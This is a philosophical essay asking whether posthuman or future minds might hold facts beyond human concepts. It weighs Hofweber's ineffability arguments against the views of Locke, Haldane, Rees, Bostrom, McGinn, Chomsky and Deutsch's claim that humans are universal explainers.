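# Could future minds be beyond our concepts? The limits of extrapolating from the present

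## What it means to say that our concepts could fail

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that the words people now use to describe the distant future, such as "government", "war", "property", "happiness" and "mind", will still apply to it. Humans may have descendants, or may build machines, with capacities far outside the present human range. Such beings are usually called *posthuman*, and their lives might consist largely of things that nobody can now think about. The strongest version of the claim is that no description anyone can give today, true or false, would apply to them.

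A concept, as the term is used here, is a way of sorting or thinking about things, and the same concept can be part of many thoughts. Someone who has the concept "debt" can think that a debt is large, that a neighbour is in debt, or that all debts should lapse after seven years. Someone who lacks the concept can neither think these things nor deny them.

A person who believes that the whole internet sits in one building in Virginia has a false thought about the internet, whereas a snail has no thoughts about it at all. The internet can still affect the snail. The snail may feel the warmth of a router it crawls over, or die from pellets that a gardener ordered online, without anything in its nervous system ever standing for an order, a payment or a network. If posthumans are to us as we are to the snail, they could change our lives or end them and we would still have no thoughts about what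 they were doing. This comparison illustrates the claim but does not yet give a reason to believe that humans are in the snail's position.

The strongest form of the claim, that none of our concepts apply to future minds, refutes itself if taken literally, because anyone who makes it is already applying present concepts such as "intelligent", "later than us" and "very different from us". A distinction in the philosopher Thomas Hofweber's *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* avoids this problem. An object about which nobody can say anything true seems paradoxical, since we can at least say that much about it. But there is no paradox in a fact that nobody can state, because we can still say plenty about it, including that we cannot state it. The version worth testing is therefore that there are some facts about future minds, perhaps most of the facts that matter, that we cannot think.

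### Four ways a future can escape us

Even that version combines several claims, because "cannot" can refer to several obstacles. A scholar in Leuven in 1500 faced at least three of them.

In February of that year Joanna of Castile gave birth to a son, Charles, in nearby Ghent, and in 1519 the seven electors of the Holy Roman Empire chose him as emperor. The scholar knew what an emperor was and how the electors picked one. He could have correctly said "that baby will be elected emperor", but he had no good way of knowing it. The result was *describable but unpredictable*, meaning that people at the time could state the possibility but could not tell whether it would come about. Some facts will never be known, even though anyone can state them. Hofweber's example is whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on 18 February 1923 was odd or even.

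The scholar would have had a different problem with inflation targeting. Under this policy, a central bank announces the rate at which it wants prices in general to rise, commonly 2 per cent a year, and moves interest rates to keep them near it. The scholar knew about expensive bread, bad coin and moneylenders, but he had no concept of a general price level, a single number that stands for the prices of thousands of goods, or of a public bank that manages such a number. So he could not have predicted the policy, doubted it or even wondered about it. A patient teacher could have explained it to him in a few weeks, starting from the bread and the coin. A future is *not yet expressible* if stating it requires a concept that nobody has yet, but that a human with an ordinary, unmodified brain could learn if taught. A missing word alone does not put a future in this category, since the scholar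 had no word for "submarine" but could have said "a ship that travels under water".

Now suppose that someone offers to read him a complete human genome aloud, a string of about three billion letters from an alphabet of four. He could be taught the biology he needs to know what the letters stand for, but teaching wouldn't shorten the string. At one letter a second, day and night, the reading would take about ninety-five years, and he would have forgotten the beginning long before the end. The genome is *out of practical reach*, meaning that it is built from parts a human can grasp but is too long or complex for a human life and memory. Hofweber, whose own term is "de facto ineffable", gives a more extreme example, the exact distance between every grain of sand on Earth and every other grain. Each of these distances is as easy to understand as the distance from London to Leeds, but there are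 too many to list. Hofweber puts the number of grains at about 10^24, and n grains form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a full statement would contain about 5 × 10^47 distances. At one a second, reciting them would take around 10^30 times the present age of the universe.

The snail illustrates the remaining obstacle. A truth is *beyond human grasp*, or in Hofweber's term "completely ineffable", if no unmodified human could think it, however much time, memory or teaching they had. Neither the scholar of 1500 nor anyone today could give an example of such a truth, because anyone who completed the sentence "no human can think that…" would have thought it. There may be no such truths, and the case for them has to rest on general arguments. Hofweber offers several, one of which starts from the honeybee.

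### The incommunicability test

Hofweber proposes what he calls the incommunicability test to distinguish truths that are beyond human grasp from those that are merely long or new. On this test, a truth is beyond our grasp if a being that knew it, had mastered a human language and wanted to help still could not convey it to us, however hard it tried.

We can apply the test to the scholar by imagining that a visitor from the present tells him each item on the list. The visitor could report the imperial election in one sentence and explain inflation targeting in a few weeks of lessons. Reciting the genome would take longer than either of them will live, but Hofweber allows unlimited time and memory when he asks what a mind can do in principle, so the visitor could finish. So nothing on the list was beyond the scholar, although in 1500 he could have stated only one item. Distance is no barrier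 either. If a star is so far away that no signal from it has reached us, a being that knew of the star could tell us its name, and we could then talk about it much as people now talk about Socrates, whom they know of only through others.

Hofweber notices a weakness in the test. The alien might just give us one of its own words (he makes up "wallereanesfsa") and let us use it. He thinks this might be enough for us to represent the property that the word stands for, even if we did not understand what we were representing. In the same way, the visitor could teach the scholar to pronounce "inflation targeting" in a few seconds. If that counted as success, hardly anything would be beyond anyone. It does not count if having a concept requires being able to use it in many thoughts, because a scholar who can only repeat the phrase cannot ask whether a target of 3 per cent would be better than one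 of 2. But there are many degrees between repeating a word and mastering it, and the test does not settle how much mastery is enough, so two people could agree on everything that happened between us and the alien and still disagree about whether it had told us anything.

### Locke, Haldane and Rees

In 1690 John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* that the universe may hold intelligent beings so far above us that we know as little of their faculties as "a worm shut up in one drawer of a cabinet" knows of ours. He held that the mind can combine its simple ideas in endless ways but cannot invent a new one, because all of them come from the senses or from the mind's attention to its own workings. People born with only four senses would have no idea of the qualities that the fifth reveals, and by the same reasoning we have no idea of what a sixth would reveal.

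Locke's reason covers less than it seems to, because people can think about things they cannot sense. No human sense detects gamma rays, yet physicists can describe them in detail without the sensation that a creature with the right organ might have. In *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*, the British biochemist and geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) calls the frequency of these rays "unimaginably but not incalculably high". Elsewhere in the book he makes the same point about the parsec, a unit of distance in astronomy that nobody can imagine but anybody can think about clearly.

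Haldane also wrote the best-known sentence on the subject, in which he suspected that the universe is "not only queerer than we suppose, but queerer than we can ...". It comes at the end of an essay that imagines how other animals would understand the world. An intellectual dog would treat smell as the mark of reality, and a bee's language would consist of verbs because bees know duties better than things. A philosophical barnacle, which can sweep a small space with its arms and see beyond it, would take what it touches as real and dismiss what it sees as "visions". Haldane concludes that man is "only a little freer than a barnacle". He argues that humans have learned one way of thinking for people and another for lifeless objects, so they treat God as a person and an electron as a thing, and get into difficulties with both.

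Haldane's remark is weak support for truths beyond human grasp. He offers it only as a suspicion, on the ground that every systematic account of the universe he had met struck him as much too simple. The remark is also about the universe, not future minds. And the fable of the barnacles can equally support the opposite conclusion. In Haldane's telling, a cleverer population on the coast of Madagascar compares the directions in which different barnacles see the same vision and calculates a third coordinate, which some call "distance". No barnacle can picture a world with three dimensions of this kind, and none seriously believes in it. But the calculation is correct, and it gave them a concept that their senses and habits seemed to rule out.

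Haldane comes closer to the present subject in "The Last Judgment", the final essay of the book, which tells the story of the end of the Earth as a broadcast to infants on Venus some forty million years from now. He chose that date because our ancestors forty million years ago were already mammals, probably recognisable as monkeys, and he thought he could imagine an equal change ahead. Four hundred million years ago they were primitive fish, and he could not imagine a change on that scale. He says that he has still had to translate the broadcast freely, because many of our descendants' elementary ideas "will be beyond our grasp". Yet he describes in plain English, with dates, how people draw power from the tides, which slows the Earth's rotation until the Moon eventually begins to fall back towards the Earth. In the story, then, later minds have ideas that are closed to us, but we can still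 follow much of what happens. Haldane took a more radical picture from the philosopher Samuel Alexander, who had proposed a new kind of being that would stand to mind as mind stands to life and life to matter. Haldane based a myth on this proposal without saying that he believed it.

Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist, has applied the idea to posthumans in several essays. In the New Statesman (2010), he suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains as Einstein's ideas are beyond a chimpanzee. He gives the reasoning more fully in an essay first published by Aeon and reprinted by Confluence as *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*. The wiring of the human brain has barely changed since our ancestors lived on the savannah, so there may be concepts, crucial to a full understanding of the physical world, that we are as unaware of as a monkey is of Darwinism.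 Some insights may have to wait for a posthuman intelligence. Rees calls this a hunch. As for who the posthumans would be, he argued in a WorldPost series that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of "wet" brains, perhaps to about what we have already, while electronic brains face fewer limits. Over a billion years, he thought, machines could develop as far as life has come since the Precambrian, and reach a level of science "that humans can't even imagine".

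These passages do not all make the same claim. In a piece for Edge, Rees observes that medieval builders worked on cathedrals that would take a century to finish because they expected no drastic change within a lifetime, whereas we cannot confidently guess the lifestyles, social structures or population sizes of a century from now. This is a claim about prediction, since anyone can state a population size. In the same piece he says that whatever creatures watch the Sun die, six billion years from now, could differ from us as much as we differ from slime mould. That describes how different they might be but leaves open whether they could explain themselves to us. The remark about the monkey and Darwinism does suggest a permanent barrier, but Rees says only that we may be unaware of certain concepts, as the scholar was unaware of inflation targeting. When he adds that physicists may never understand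 the basic nature of space and time because the mathematics is "just too hard", he could mean that it would take longer than a human career or that it is beyond a human brain. If Haldane was right about the parsec, "can't even imagine" is also a weaker claim than it sounds.

Like Rees, many people confuse "we cannot predict it", "we have no word for it" and "we could never understand it", and they usually end up claiming the last. For example, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described a prediction horizon, the point past which a given forecaster can no longer say anything reliable, and readers often mistake this limit on prediction for a limit on thought. We therefore have to judge each argument for the snail comparison by which of the four obstacles it establishes. Rapid technical change is good evidence that we cannot predict the next century, but it is no evidence that the people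 or machines living then would be unable to tell us about it. Earlier generations lacked concepts we now have, which is good evidence that our descendants will have some that we lack. But we learned ours with the same kind of brain that the scholar had in 1500, so this does not show that we would be unable to learn theirs.

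## The argument from simpler animals

A honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but no honeybee could represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece. Hofweber starts from this contrast in what he considers perhaps the most forceful argument for truths beyond human grasp. It has three steps:

1. A honeybee can represent some facts, but it could never represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece.
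2. Humans can represent that fact, but nothing shows that we stand at the top of the scale of representational power. We can imagine aliens or gods who look down on us as we look down on the bee.
3. So there are probably facts that stand to us as the Greek crisis stands to the bee.

Hofweber's aliens need not exist, since he uses them only to illustrate that a mind's limits are separate from the facts. Animals other than the bee can also illustrate this. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, Hofweber (2016) describes a squirrel outside his office window that cannot represent the role of social media in marketing. The physicist David Wolpert, in an essay that the Santa Fe Institute excerpted, suspects that his dog, which can sit on command, cannot imagine that the metal can holding its food comes from processed rocks.

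A general argument can establish that there are facts beyond us, even though nobody can give an example, since stating such a fact would show that it was not beyond us. We often know that something exists without being able to pick it out. For example, millions of Londoners are not bald, and none of them has as many as a million hairs, so at least two of them must have exactly the same number, although nobody could say which two.

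Unlike the argument about hair, the argument about bees is not a proof. Its third step relies on a point about luck that Hofweber makes in *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, a post for OUPblog. Our brains are bigger than a squirrel's and much smaller than a truck, and it would be lucky if brains of just our size could represent everything there is, so we shouldn't count on it. But we know that the squirrel misses something because we can see what it misses. Nobody has seen what a truck-sized brain would add, so the squirrel's case alone doesn't show whether there is anything left to add. Hofweber gives three further arguments that there is.

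### Evolution, counting and coincidence

Our ancestors survived by dealing with stable, middle-sized objects that they needed to eat or avoid. Hofweber sees no reason why a mind that developed for this purpose should be able to represent all of reality. We already know that very small things are quite unlike sticks and antelopes. He concludes that we should expect a built-in limit on what we can think.

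The very small is an awkward example for him, because physicists discovered how different it is by describing it. A defender can answer that we only hear about the successes. If some other part of reality had defeated human concepts altogether, there would be no physics of it. That is fair, but the success is still some evidence about our limits. If there is a built-in limit, it is much looser than one would guess from what our ancestors needed.

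The next argument compares the number of sentences with the number of facts. A language has finitely many basic words, and every sentence has a finite length. In principle, we could therefore number all its sentences by listing the one-word sentences alphabetically, then the two-word sentences, and so on. Mathematicians call a collection whose members can be numbered in a list *countable*.

The real numbers, which include the fractions and also endless decimals such as π, cannot all be put on a list. Given any list of real numbers between 0 and 1, written as decimals, we can construct a decimal that is missing from it. Its first digit is 5, unless the first number on the list has 5 as its first digit, in which case it is 4. Its second digit is chosen in the same way from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new decimal therefore differs from every number on the list in at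 least one place. Each real number *r* also gives a different fact, namely that *r* is a real number, so there are uncountably many facts but only countably many sentences.

One sentence can state many facts, though, because words such as "I", "that" and "now" pick out different things on different occasions. "I'll have another of those" may be about beer in one bar and peanuts in the next. Hofweber doubts that this helps much with real numbers. Nobody can point at an endless decimal, and pointing at a stick and saying "that length" fixes the length only roughly, which leaves uncountably many candidates. The argument also has a general form that would hold even if context did help. However many facts humans can state, some set *S* has more members, since for any set there is a larger one. For each member *a* of *S* there is the fact that *a* is a member of *S*. So there are more facts of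 this kind than we can state.

Logicians have found a problem with a similar argument, which Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz (2011) call the "math-tea argument" in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory*. The argument is that some real numbers have no definition, because there are uncountably many real numbers and only countably many definitions. A number is definable in a given mathematical structure if some formula in its language is true only of that number. On a bare number line, where we can say only which of two points comes first, no number is definable because all the points look alike. With addition and multiplication, we can define √2 and every other real number that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, but no others. More structure makes more numbers definable, but in any fixed structure with a countable language, the math-tea argument works and many real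 numbers remain undefinable.

The math-tea argument fails when definitions can refer to the whole universe of sets. To count the definable numbers there, we would have to match each number with its definition, and for reasons related to Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth, set theory has no general way to express "this formula defines that number". Hamkins and colleagues show that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they have models in which every real number is definable. *Every countable model of arithmetic or set theory has a pointwise-definable end extension* (2022) concludes that nobody can carry out the math-tea argument as ordinary mathematics. The usual axioms and some counting are therefore not enough to prove that we can't define every real number, though this does not show that we can.

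A simpler objection is that this argument yields dull facts. They all have the form "*r* is a real number" or "*a* is a member of *S*", which we understand. We lack only a name for *r*, and the incommunicability test allows a being that had one to lend it to us. Hofweber agrees that once we may borrow names for objects, arguments from cardinality "won't get off the ground".

A defender would do better to look for facts whose form is missing from human thought. The simplest sentences attach a property to an object, as in "the bread is stale". In "the bread is stale because the window was open", "because" joins two complete sentences, and it isn't clear how to put the same fact into the simpler form. A mind that could only attach properties to objects would miss every explanation, and learning more names would not help it. Hofweber asks why, if one form of sentence is not enough, human languages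 should contain all the forms that there are facts for. If our minds have no room for some form, an alien could not teach it to us as it could teach us a name. This is the most interesting way in which facts could be beyond us, but Hofweber gives no independent evidence that any form is missing and relies on the bee and our evolved make-up to make it likely.

Hofweber's last argument is about coincidence. The facts are separate from what humans can think, so if the two matched exactly, there should be an explanation. The world shapes our minds, but that explains only why our thoughts are sometimes accurate, not why they would cover everything. The match would make sense if our minds shaped the world, but electrons much like today's existed before humans did. The world may be simple enough for us to grasp completely, or our minds may have just reached the level needed to grasp everything,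 but Hofweber doubts both.

A perfect match could have other explanations. Some writers think that humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand whatever can be understood. Hofweber himself ultimately holds that no fact is beyond us, because of what he thinks we do when we talk about facts. A perfect match would be surprising to anyone who rejects both ideas. But a single missing fact would make the match imperfect, so this argument leaves open whether we miss nearly everything or nearly nothing.

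### Bostrom's modes of being

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, applies the comparison with animals to posthumans. Chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human, with our ambitions, philosophies, complicated societies and subtle relationships. Similarly, he suggests, we may be unable to form a "realistic intuitive understanding" of what it would be like to be posthuman. A diagram of the space of possible *modes of being* (roughly, sets of capacities and other general conditions of life) marks the parts accessible to animals, humans, moderately enhanced humans and posthumans. The diagram is not drawn to scale, and Bostrom thinks the human part is tiny.

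His claim is weaker than Hofweber's in one respect. He says we need not suppose that posthumans would have concepts that no finite sentence of our language could express. He compares our position to being unable to visualise a sphere in 200 dimensions, or to read every book in the Library of Congress and remember it all. Neither example suggests a truth that no human could think. Reading and remembering the whole library is clearly out of practical reach. The sphere is similar to Haldane's parsec, since a student can write down its equation, which sets the sum of 200 squares equal to a constant, and prove things about it without picturing anything.

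Bostrom adds that experience could also extend beyond ours. We could in principle acquire new senses for infrared light or radio signals, and he sees no reason to think that the human ability to enjoy music or a joke exhausts what is possible. If he is right, most of the ways a life can feel are closed to us, but being unable to have an experience is different from being unable to state a fact. Hofweber points out that people who say "I can't tell you how happy I am" can state how happy they are, namely very happy, but their words cannot make the listener feel it. The same would apply to a posthuman's new sense, as it does to the sixth sense that Locke imagined.

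The gap between describing a life and feeling it matters more when we ask what is valuable. Bostrom borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is a value for you exactly when you would want to want it if you were fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as you can. Suppose some posthuman pleasure or kind of friendship would pass this test, but nobody with a human brain can be acquainted with it. It is then already a value for us, because of the dispositions we have now, even though we neither want it nor want to want it. So we could be wrong about how good a future is even if we could list everything that happens in it. We can understand the question of whether an unfamiliar way of living would win us over if we knew it from the inside, but we may be unable to answer it while we are still human.

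### Ladders and language

Hofweber's comparison ranks all minds on a single scale, with squirrels below us and perhaps gods above. Real animals don't fit neatly into such a ranking. Bostrom mentions that some have sonar, a sense of magnetic direction or a much keener sense of smell than ours, and that tortoises live longer than we do. If minds differ in many separate ways, it's unclear what "higher than us" means, and we can't assume that there is a level above ours just because there are many below.

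The defender can drop the claim that minds form a ladder and keep the argument. The argument requires only that some possible mind could represent a fact we cannot, and the more ways a mind can fall short, the less likely it is to be at the maximum in all of them. I think this reply succeeds, but it has a drawback.

Only differences that affect which facts a mind can represent matter to this argument. A long life does not affect this, and neither does sonar, since physicists can describe echoes that nobody can hear.

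Language is a more serious difficulty for the argument. The squirrel does not wonder about Greece or what worries the people in the street, and nobody can tell it. Humans can ask about things they do not understand, invent words and notation, and learn from those who know more. We can even ask whether there are facts we cannot think. If this open-ended ability is the main difference between us and squirrels, our record since acquiring it is a better guide to our limits than the squirrel's record. The limits of other species would then tell us little about our own.

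Hofweber anticipates part of this. He grants that a bee may have no concepts at all, and that its brain may merely carry information, as a thermometer does. He replies that we can still point to information the bee cannot carry, and aliens might likewise point to thoughts we cannot have. The defender can also say that we can ask whether some facts are beyond us without being able to form a question about any particular one. Language may have limits of its own, too. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) calls it perhaps the most important aid to thought that humanity has developed, yet "horribly limited". These replies keep the possibility open, but they do not restore the original inference, because they no longer rely on what we have observed in animals.

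### Why we never seem to meet the missing facts

If many facts were beyond us, we would expect to run into some of them. Hofweber imagines a creature that can think only about things whose English names begin with the letter *b*. It could think about bread and banks but not about flour or money, and it would constantly notice that its thoughts left something out. Nothing like this seems to happen to us. We do not open a door and find that we cannot describe what is inside, and scientists do not regularly report that the answer to their question lies outside human concepts. The simplest explanation is that there are no facts our concepts leave out.

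Hofweber offers another, which he calls the *sub-algebra hypothesis*. Suppose the whole numbers, positive and negative, could think, and had concepts for one another and for addition, subtraction and multiplication. They could ask what 7 minus 8 is, or 8 times 3, and the answer would always be a whole number. In mathematical terms, the whole numbers are *closed* under these three operations. So they would naturally conclude that nothing else existed. Yet infinitely many fractions lie between any two of them. If they had a name for ½, they could reach 1½ by addition and ¼ by multiplication, but never ⅓. With division they could reach every fraction, but they have no concept of it.

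Hofweber suggests that human thought may be closed in a similar way, with "what caused this?" and "what explains this?" in place of the arithmetical operations. If we can think of an event or a fact, we can also state its cause or explanation, even if we don't know that it is the right one. However long we kept asking why, we would never reach a fact we couldn't think of. Yet such facts might be all around us. In the second part of the essay, *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (Blog of the APA), he gives the example of a squirrel living on the window sill of the Athens unemployment office.

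On this hypothesis, we don't need the missing facts for ordinary inquiry, such as finding out why a car won't start or what killed the dinosaurs. They matter for questions about reality as a whole, such as whether everything is material. If whole numbers could think and asked whether everything is a whole number, they could state both possible answers, but the wrong one would seem obviously true to them. We may be in the same position when we ask about reality as a whole.

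The hypothesis explains how we could be missing facts without noticing, but it is not evidence that we are. Suppose the other arguments leave someone 80 per cent confident that some facts are beyond us. She splits this equally between a closed system, whose gaps we would never notice, and a ragged one, whose gaps we would have noticed by now. We have noticed none, so she should rule out the ragged system. That leaves 40 points for the closed system and 20 for the possibility that nothing is missing, so her confidence that something is missing falls to 40 out of 60, or about 67 per cent. The numbers are invented, but her confidence would fall as long as she had given the ragged system any chance at all. Hofweber insists that his hypothesis is unlike the idle worry that there are invisible people in the room, because we have positive reasons to believe in the missing facts. He is right only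 to the extent that the bee, evolution and the demand for an explanation supply those reasons.

### From missing facts to future minds

Even if there are facts we cannot grasp, they might have little bearing on future beings. If the only facts we missed were about real numbers without names, we would miss uncountably many and could still describe any posthuman's life accurately. The snail comparison also requires that posthumans will exist, that they will have forms of thought we lack and not just more speed and memory, that much of what they do will depend on those forms, and that they could not explain it to us.

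The sub-algebra hypothesis makes the comparison harder to defend. A snail's representations are not closed under causes, since it feels the router's warmth but cannot represent the router. Hofweber supposes that ours are closed. If posthumans changed our lives for reasons that no human could think, we could describe some events but not their explanations, and our representations would no longer be closed. Even if they are closed only until posthumans change that, we would notice the change, as the creature with the *b*-words does, and could still describe much of what was going on. Hofweber says his superior aliens would have better spaceships and might easily invade the Earth, and we can understand both claims.

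The Greek crisis does suggest one way that new minds could bring about new facts. Unlike electrons, economic crises exist only because there are creatures with concepts such as money and debt. Posthumans with new concepts could likewise create institutions, and troubles, that do not exist now and that nobody can yet describe. But the scholar of 1500 could not have described inflation targeting either, and a patient teacher could have explained it to him. To show that posthuman affairs would be as far beyond us as the Greek crisis is beyond bees, one would need a reason to think that such teaching would fail with us.

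## Whether human understanding has an upper limit

If even a teacher with unlimited patience could not make us understand something, the cause would have to lie in the make-up of the human mind. Some philosophers and linguists believe that this make-up prevents us from ever understanding certain truths. The physicist David Deutsch believes that humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand.

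### Three arguments for a limit

The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, uses *epistemic boundedness* to mean that something inside us restricts which problems humans can solve, and therefore what we can know. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, summarise his argument for it. Every finite thinking system has its own structure, which restricts the representations it can process, so there are bound to be thoughts that humans are "unequipped to think". The argument does not depend on evolution, and it applies equally to posthumans and machines.

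A mind with a structure has limits, but tools as simple as a pencil may remove them. Fodor describes, without endorsing, a theory that short-term memory is like a box that holds about seven items, so that some fall out when you put in more. People get around this built-in limit by writing lists. A laptop also has a fixed structure, yet it can run any program that fits in its memory. The snail comparison applies to us only if our minds' structure rules out some thoughts whatever tools we use, and Fodor's general argument doesn't show that it does.

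The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds can solve in principle, from *mysteries*, which they cannot. According to Boudry and colleagues, he thinks that all our science depends on a "science-forming faculty", and that anyone who accepts modern biology must regard it as a truism that this faculty has limits. He often compares mental faculties to bodily organs, and has suggested that the features that make us good at some intellectual tasks may make us bad at others. The comparison makes this plausible, since the genes that give a human embryo arms also prevent it from growing wings. But people can still fly, because they can use their arms to build aeroplanes. To establish that something is a mystery, one would have to show that the science-forming faculty cannot similarly create tools that overcome its limits.

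In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn claims that we cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. Neither Fodor's argument nor Chomsky's truism identifies a particular thing we cannot understand. McGinn can identify this truth without stating it because he describes it as the answer to a question. He calls our situation *cognitive closure*. A mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. McGinn's example is a mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has sensed, as David Hume thought ours were. Such a mind could notice that a gas in a sealed vessel presses harder on the walls when it is hot, and could wonder why, but it could never find out because it could not form the idea of a molecule.

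McGinn is sure that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and he calls this property P. We could look for P by introspection or by observing the brain. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Our senses show us the brain as an object in space with smaller objects moving inside it, and McGinn thinks no arrangement of things in space would ever let us understand why there is experience as well. Scientists do go beyond their senses by inference, but he thinks inference never takes them far enough from what they observe. We got the idea of a molecule, for instance, by thinking of much smaller objects of the kind we can see. He argues that we need only more physical properties to explain physical observations of the brain, so inference from them would never lead us to P.

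The last step of McGinn's argument is the weakest. Physicists now describe particles with mathematical objects that are not small versions of anything anyone has seen. McGinn grants that our mathematical concepts seem to come from neither the senses nor introspection, and he suggests that a mind that formed all its concepts this way might solve the problem easily. Humans already form some concepts this way, and he does not explain why we couldn't use them here. He also mentions Locke, who argued that our senses constrain our ideas of matter so tightly that we can never have a true science of matter. McGinn agrees that this now looks wrong.

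Even if McGinn is right, his argument would give posthumans no advantage over us. He calls a problem *relatively* closed if some possible minds could solve it and *absolutely* closed if none could, and he would not be surprised if this one were absolutely closed. In a footnote he says that our descendants will still be stumped, however large their frontal lobes, so long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. Being much better at human thinking would not help them, because they would need another way of forming concepts.

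### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls humans *universal explainers*. One of his reasons comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads, writes and erases symbols according to a table of rules. With enough time and memory, a suitable machine of this kind can imitate any other, so it is called a *universal* computer. Deutsch also claims that a universal computer could simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in a brain, as accurately as we like.

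A person with a pencil and enough paper can do everything a Turing machine can do. So if a posthuman's thinking is a physical process, a human could in principle work through it step by step. The posthuman might be much faster and remember far more, but we can get speed and memory from our own computers. Deutsch concludes that no being could have a kind of understanding that humans could not have.

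The theory of computation is about carrying out processes, and that conclusion is about understanding them, so the theory does not establish it. Suppose the visitor from the present gives the scholar of 1500 a rule for changing the number on a slip of paper: add half of the amount by which it exceeds 2, then add another 2. If the slip says 4, he writes 7. This is a well-known rule of thumb for setting interest rates, applied to a month in which inflation is 4 per cent, the target is 2 per cent and the economy is running at its normal capacity. He could give the right answer every month for the rest of his life and never acquire the concept of inflation. If we worked through a posthuman's thoughts on paper, we might likewise carry out a much larger number of steps correctly without acquiring the concepts behind them.

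Deutsch thinks that understanding takes more than following rules, and that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses. A defender can say that the scholar might eventually work out in this way what the numbers stand for. But that assumes a second kind of universality, the ability to reach every explanation by guesswork and criticism. A mind that can run every program might still lack this ability, because some good guesses may require concepts that it would never come up with. To support the second kind, Deutsch gives examples of other systems that became universal after a modest improvement. For instance, once the value of a digit depends on its place, ten signs are enough to write every whole number. Perhaps human creativity made a similar jump. But Turing could prove that his machine was universal because he had written down exactly how it worked, and nobody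 can yet do that for creativity.

Deutsch also argues that believing in a part of the world we could never explain is like believing in the supernatural. That part would affect the part we think we can explain, so we could not really explain that either. But something is not inexplicable just because one mind cannot explain it. No snail could explain how slug pellets kill snails, for example, even though nothing supernatural is involved.

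In *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*, Hofweber (2021) also denies that there is a limit, but he argues from language. "I need an assistant" implies "I need something", even if I need no particular assistant. He takes this "something" to abbreviate an endless string of sentences joined by "or": I need an assistant, or I need a pencil, and so on for every way our language can complete the sentence. "Every" similarly abbreviates a string joined by "and". On this reading, "we can state every fact" means that if bread is stale then we can state that bread is stale, and if snow is white then we can state that snow is white, and so on. Each part is true, because we have just stated the fact in question. So the whole is true, and we can know this without examining the world.

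In this chapter Hofweber applies the argument only to the forms that facts can take, though elsewhere he defends a version that covers all facts. The argument depends on a disputed theory of what we mean by "every fact". Even if he is right about that, people whose language had no word for "because", and no other way to express it, could use his argument to show that they could state every fact. They would be right in their own sense of "every fact", but we could still explain things to one another that we could not explain to them. The argument therefore offers little reassurance that we could understand everything posthumans might say to one another.

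### Understanding what nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two senses of "understand". We understand part of the world if we have an accurate theory of it, and we understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to us. We can have either kind of understanding without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre, is easy to grasp but false. Science could also give us a true theory that nobody ever finds intuitive.

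The tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, is a shape we can describe but not picture, like Bostrom's sphere in 200 dimensions. We can describe each corner of a square of side 1 by two numbers, each 0 or 1, which gives four corners. A cube takes three such numbers and has eight corners, so a tesseract takes four and has sixteen. An edge joins two corners that differ in exactly one number, so each corner of a tesseract lies on four edges. Since every edge has two ends, a tesseract has 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between opposite corners is √2 for the square, √3 for the cube and √4 for the tesseract, so the tesseract's longest diagonal is exactly twice as long as its side.

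The tesseract extends a shape we already know. Quantum mechanics, the theory of very small things, is a harder test because it breaks with habits of thought that work everywhere else. Normally, giving something a second way to happen cannot make it less likely. Suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes. Quantum mechanics assigns each route a number called an *amplitude*, which can be negative (or, more generally, a complex number). To get the probability, we add the amplitudes of the open routes and square the size of the result. In one common arrangement of mirrors, the amplitudes are ½ and −½. The particle then arrives a quarter of the time when only one route is open, but never when both are open, because the amplitudes cancel.

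It is hard to say what the particle is doing in the meantime. Boudry and colleagues note that physicists do not even try to agree on a true picture of a quantum state, though their predictions are extremely accurate. One version of the theory replaces amplitudes with something closer to ordinary probabilities, except that they can be negative. Beginners have to trust the algebra, but experts often know roughly what answer to expect before they calculate it, and can feel that a result is wrong before they can say why. Metaphors help them, and one metaphor can rest on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which had once been a baffling idea itself. Newton had explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain.

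Unlike the scholar with his slips, a physicist can ask what would happen if one route were slightly longer or if there were a third, and can work out the answer. She can use the concept of an amplitude in many of her thoughts, so she has the concept even though she cannot picture what it describes. Notation can therefore give people new concepts if it connects with enough of the questions they already know how to ask.

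Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens argued from evolution, as Hofweber does, and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time. We now understand it, though our biology has changed little since then, so the aliens were wrong about what such brains could do with mathematics, instruments and one another's help. *On Fodor's Problem* similarly argues that there is no reason to think one person's unaided thought can do what science can. So it matters whether we are asking about a brain alone or one with a library and a thousand colleagues. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals are like adding machines, which can do only a few fixed things, while humans may be more like universal computers, which can be reprogrammed. If true, that would answer the honeybee argument, but they offer it only as a possibility.

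The criticism of McGinn is only partly fair. Vlerick and Boudry quote passages from his 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy* in which he does little more than report bafflement. In his 1989 paper, bafflement is only his reason for investigating, and his argument is about how we form concepts. If that argument worked, we would never obtain the theory at all, intuitive or not. Vlerick and Boudry admit in a footnote that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything.

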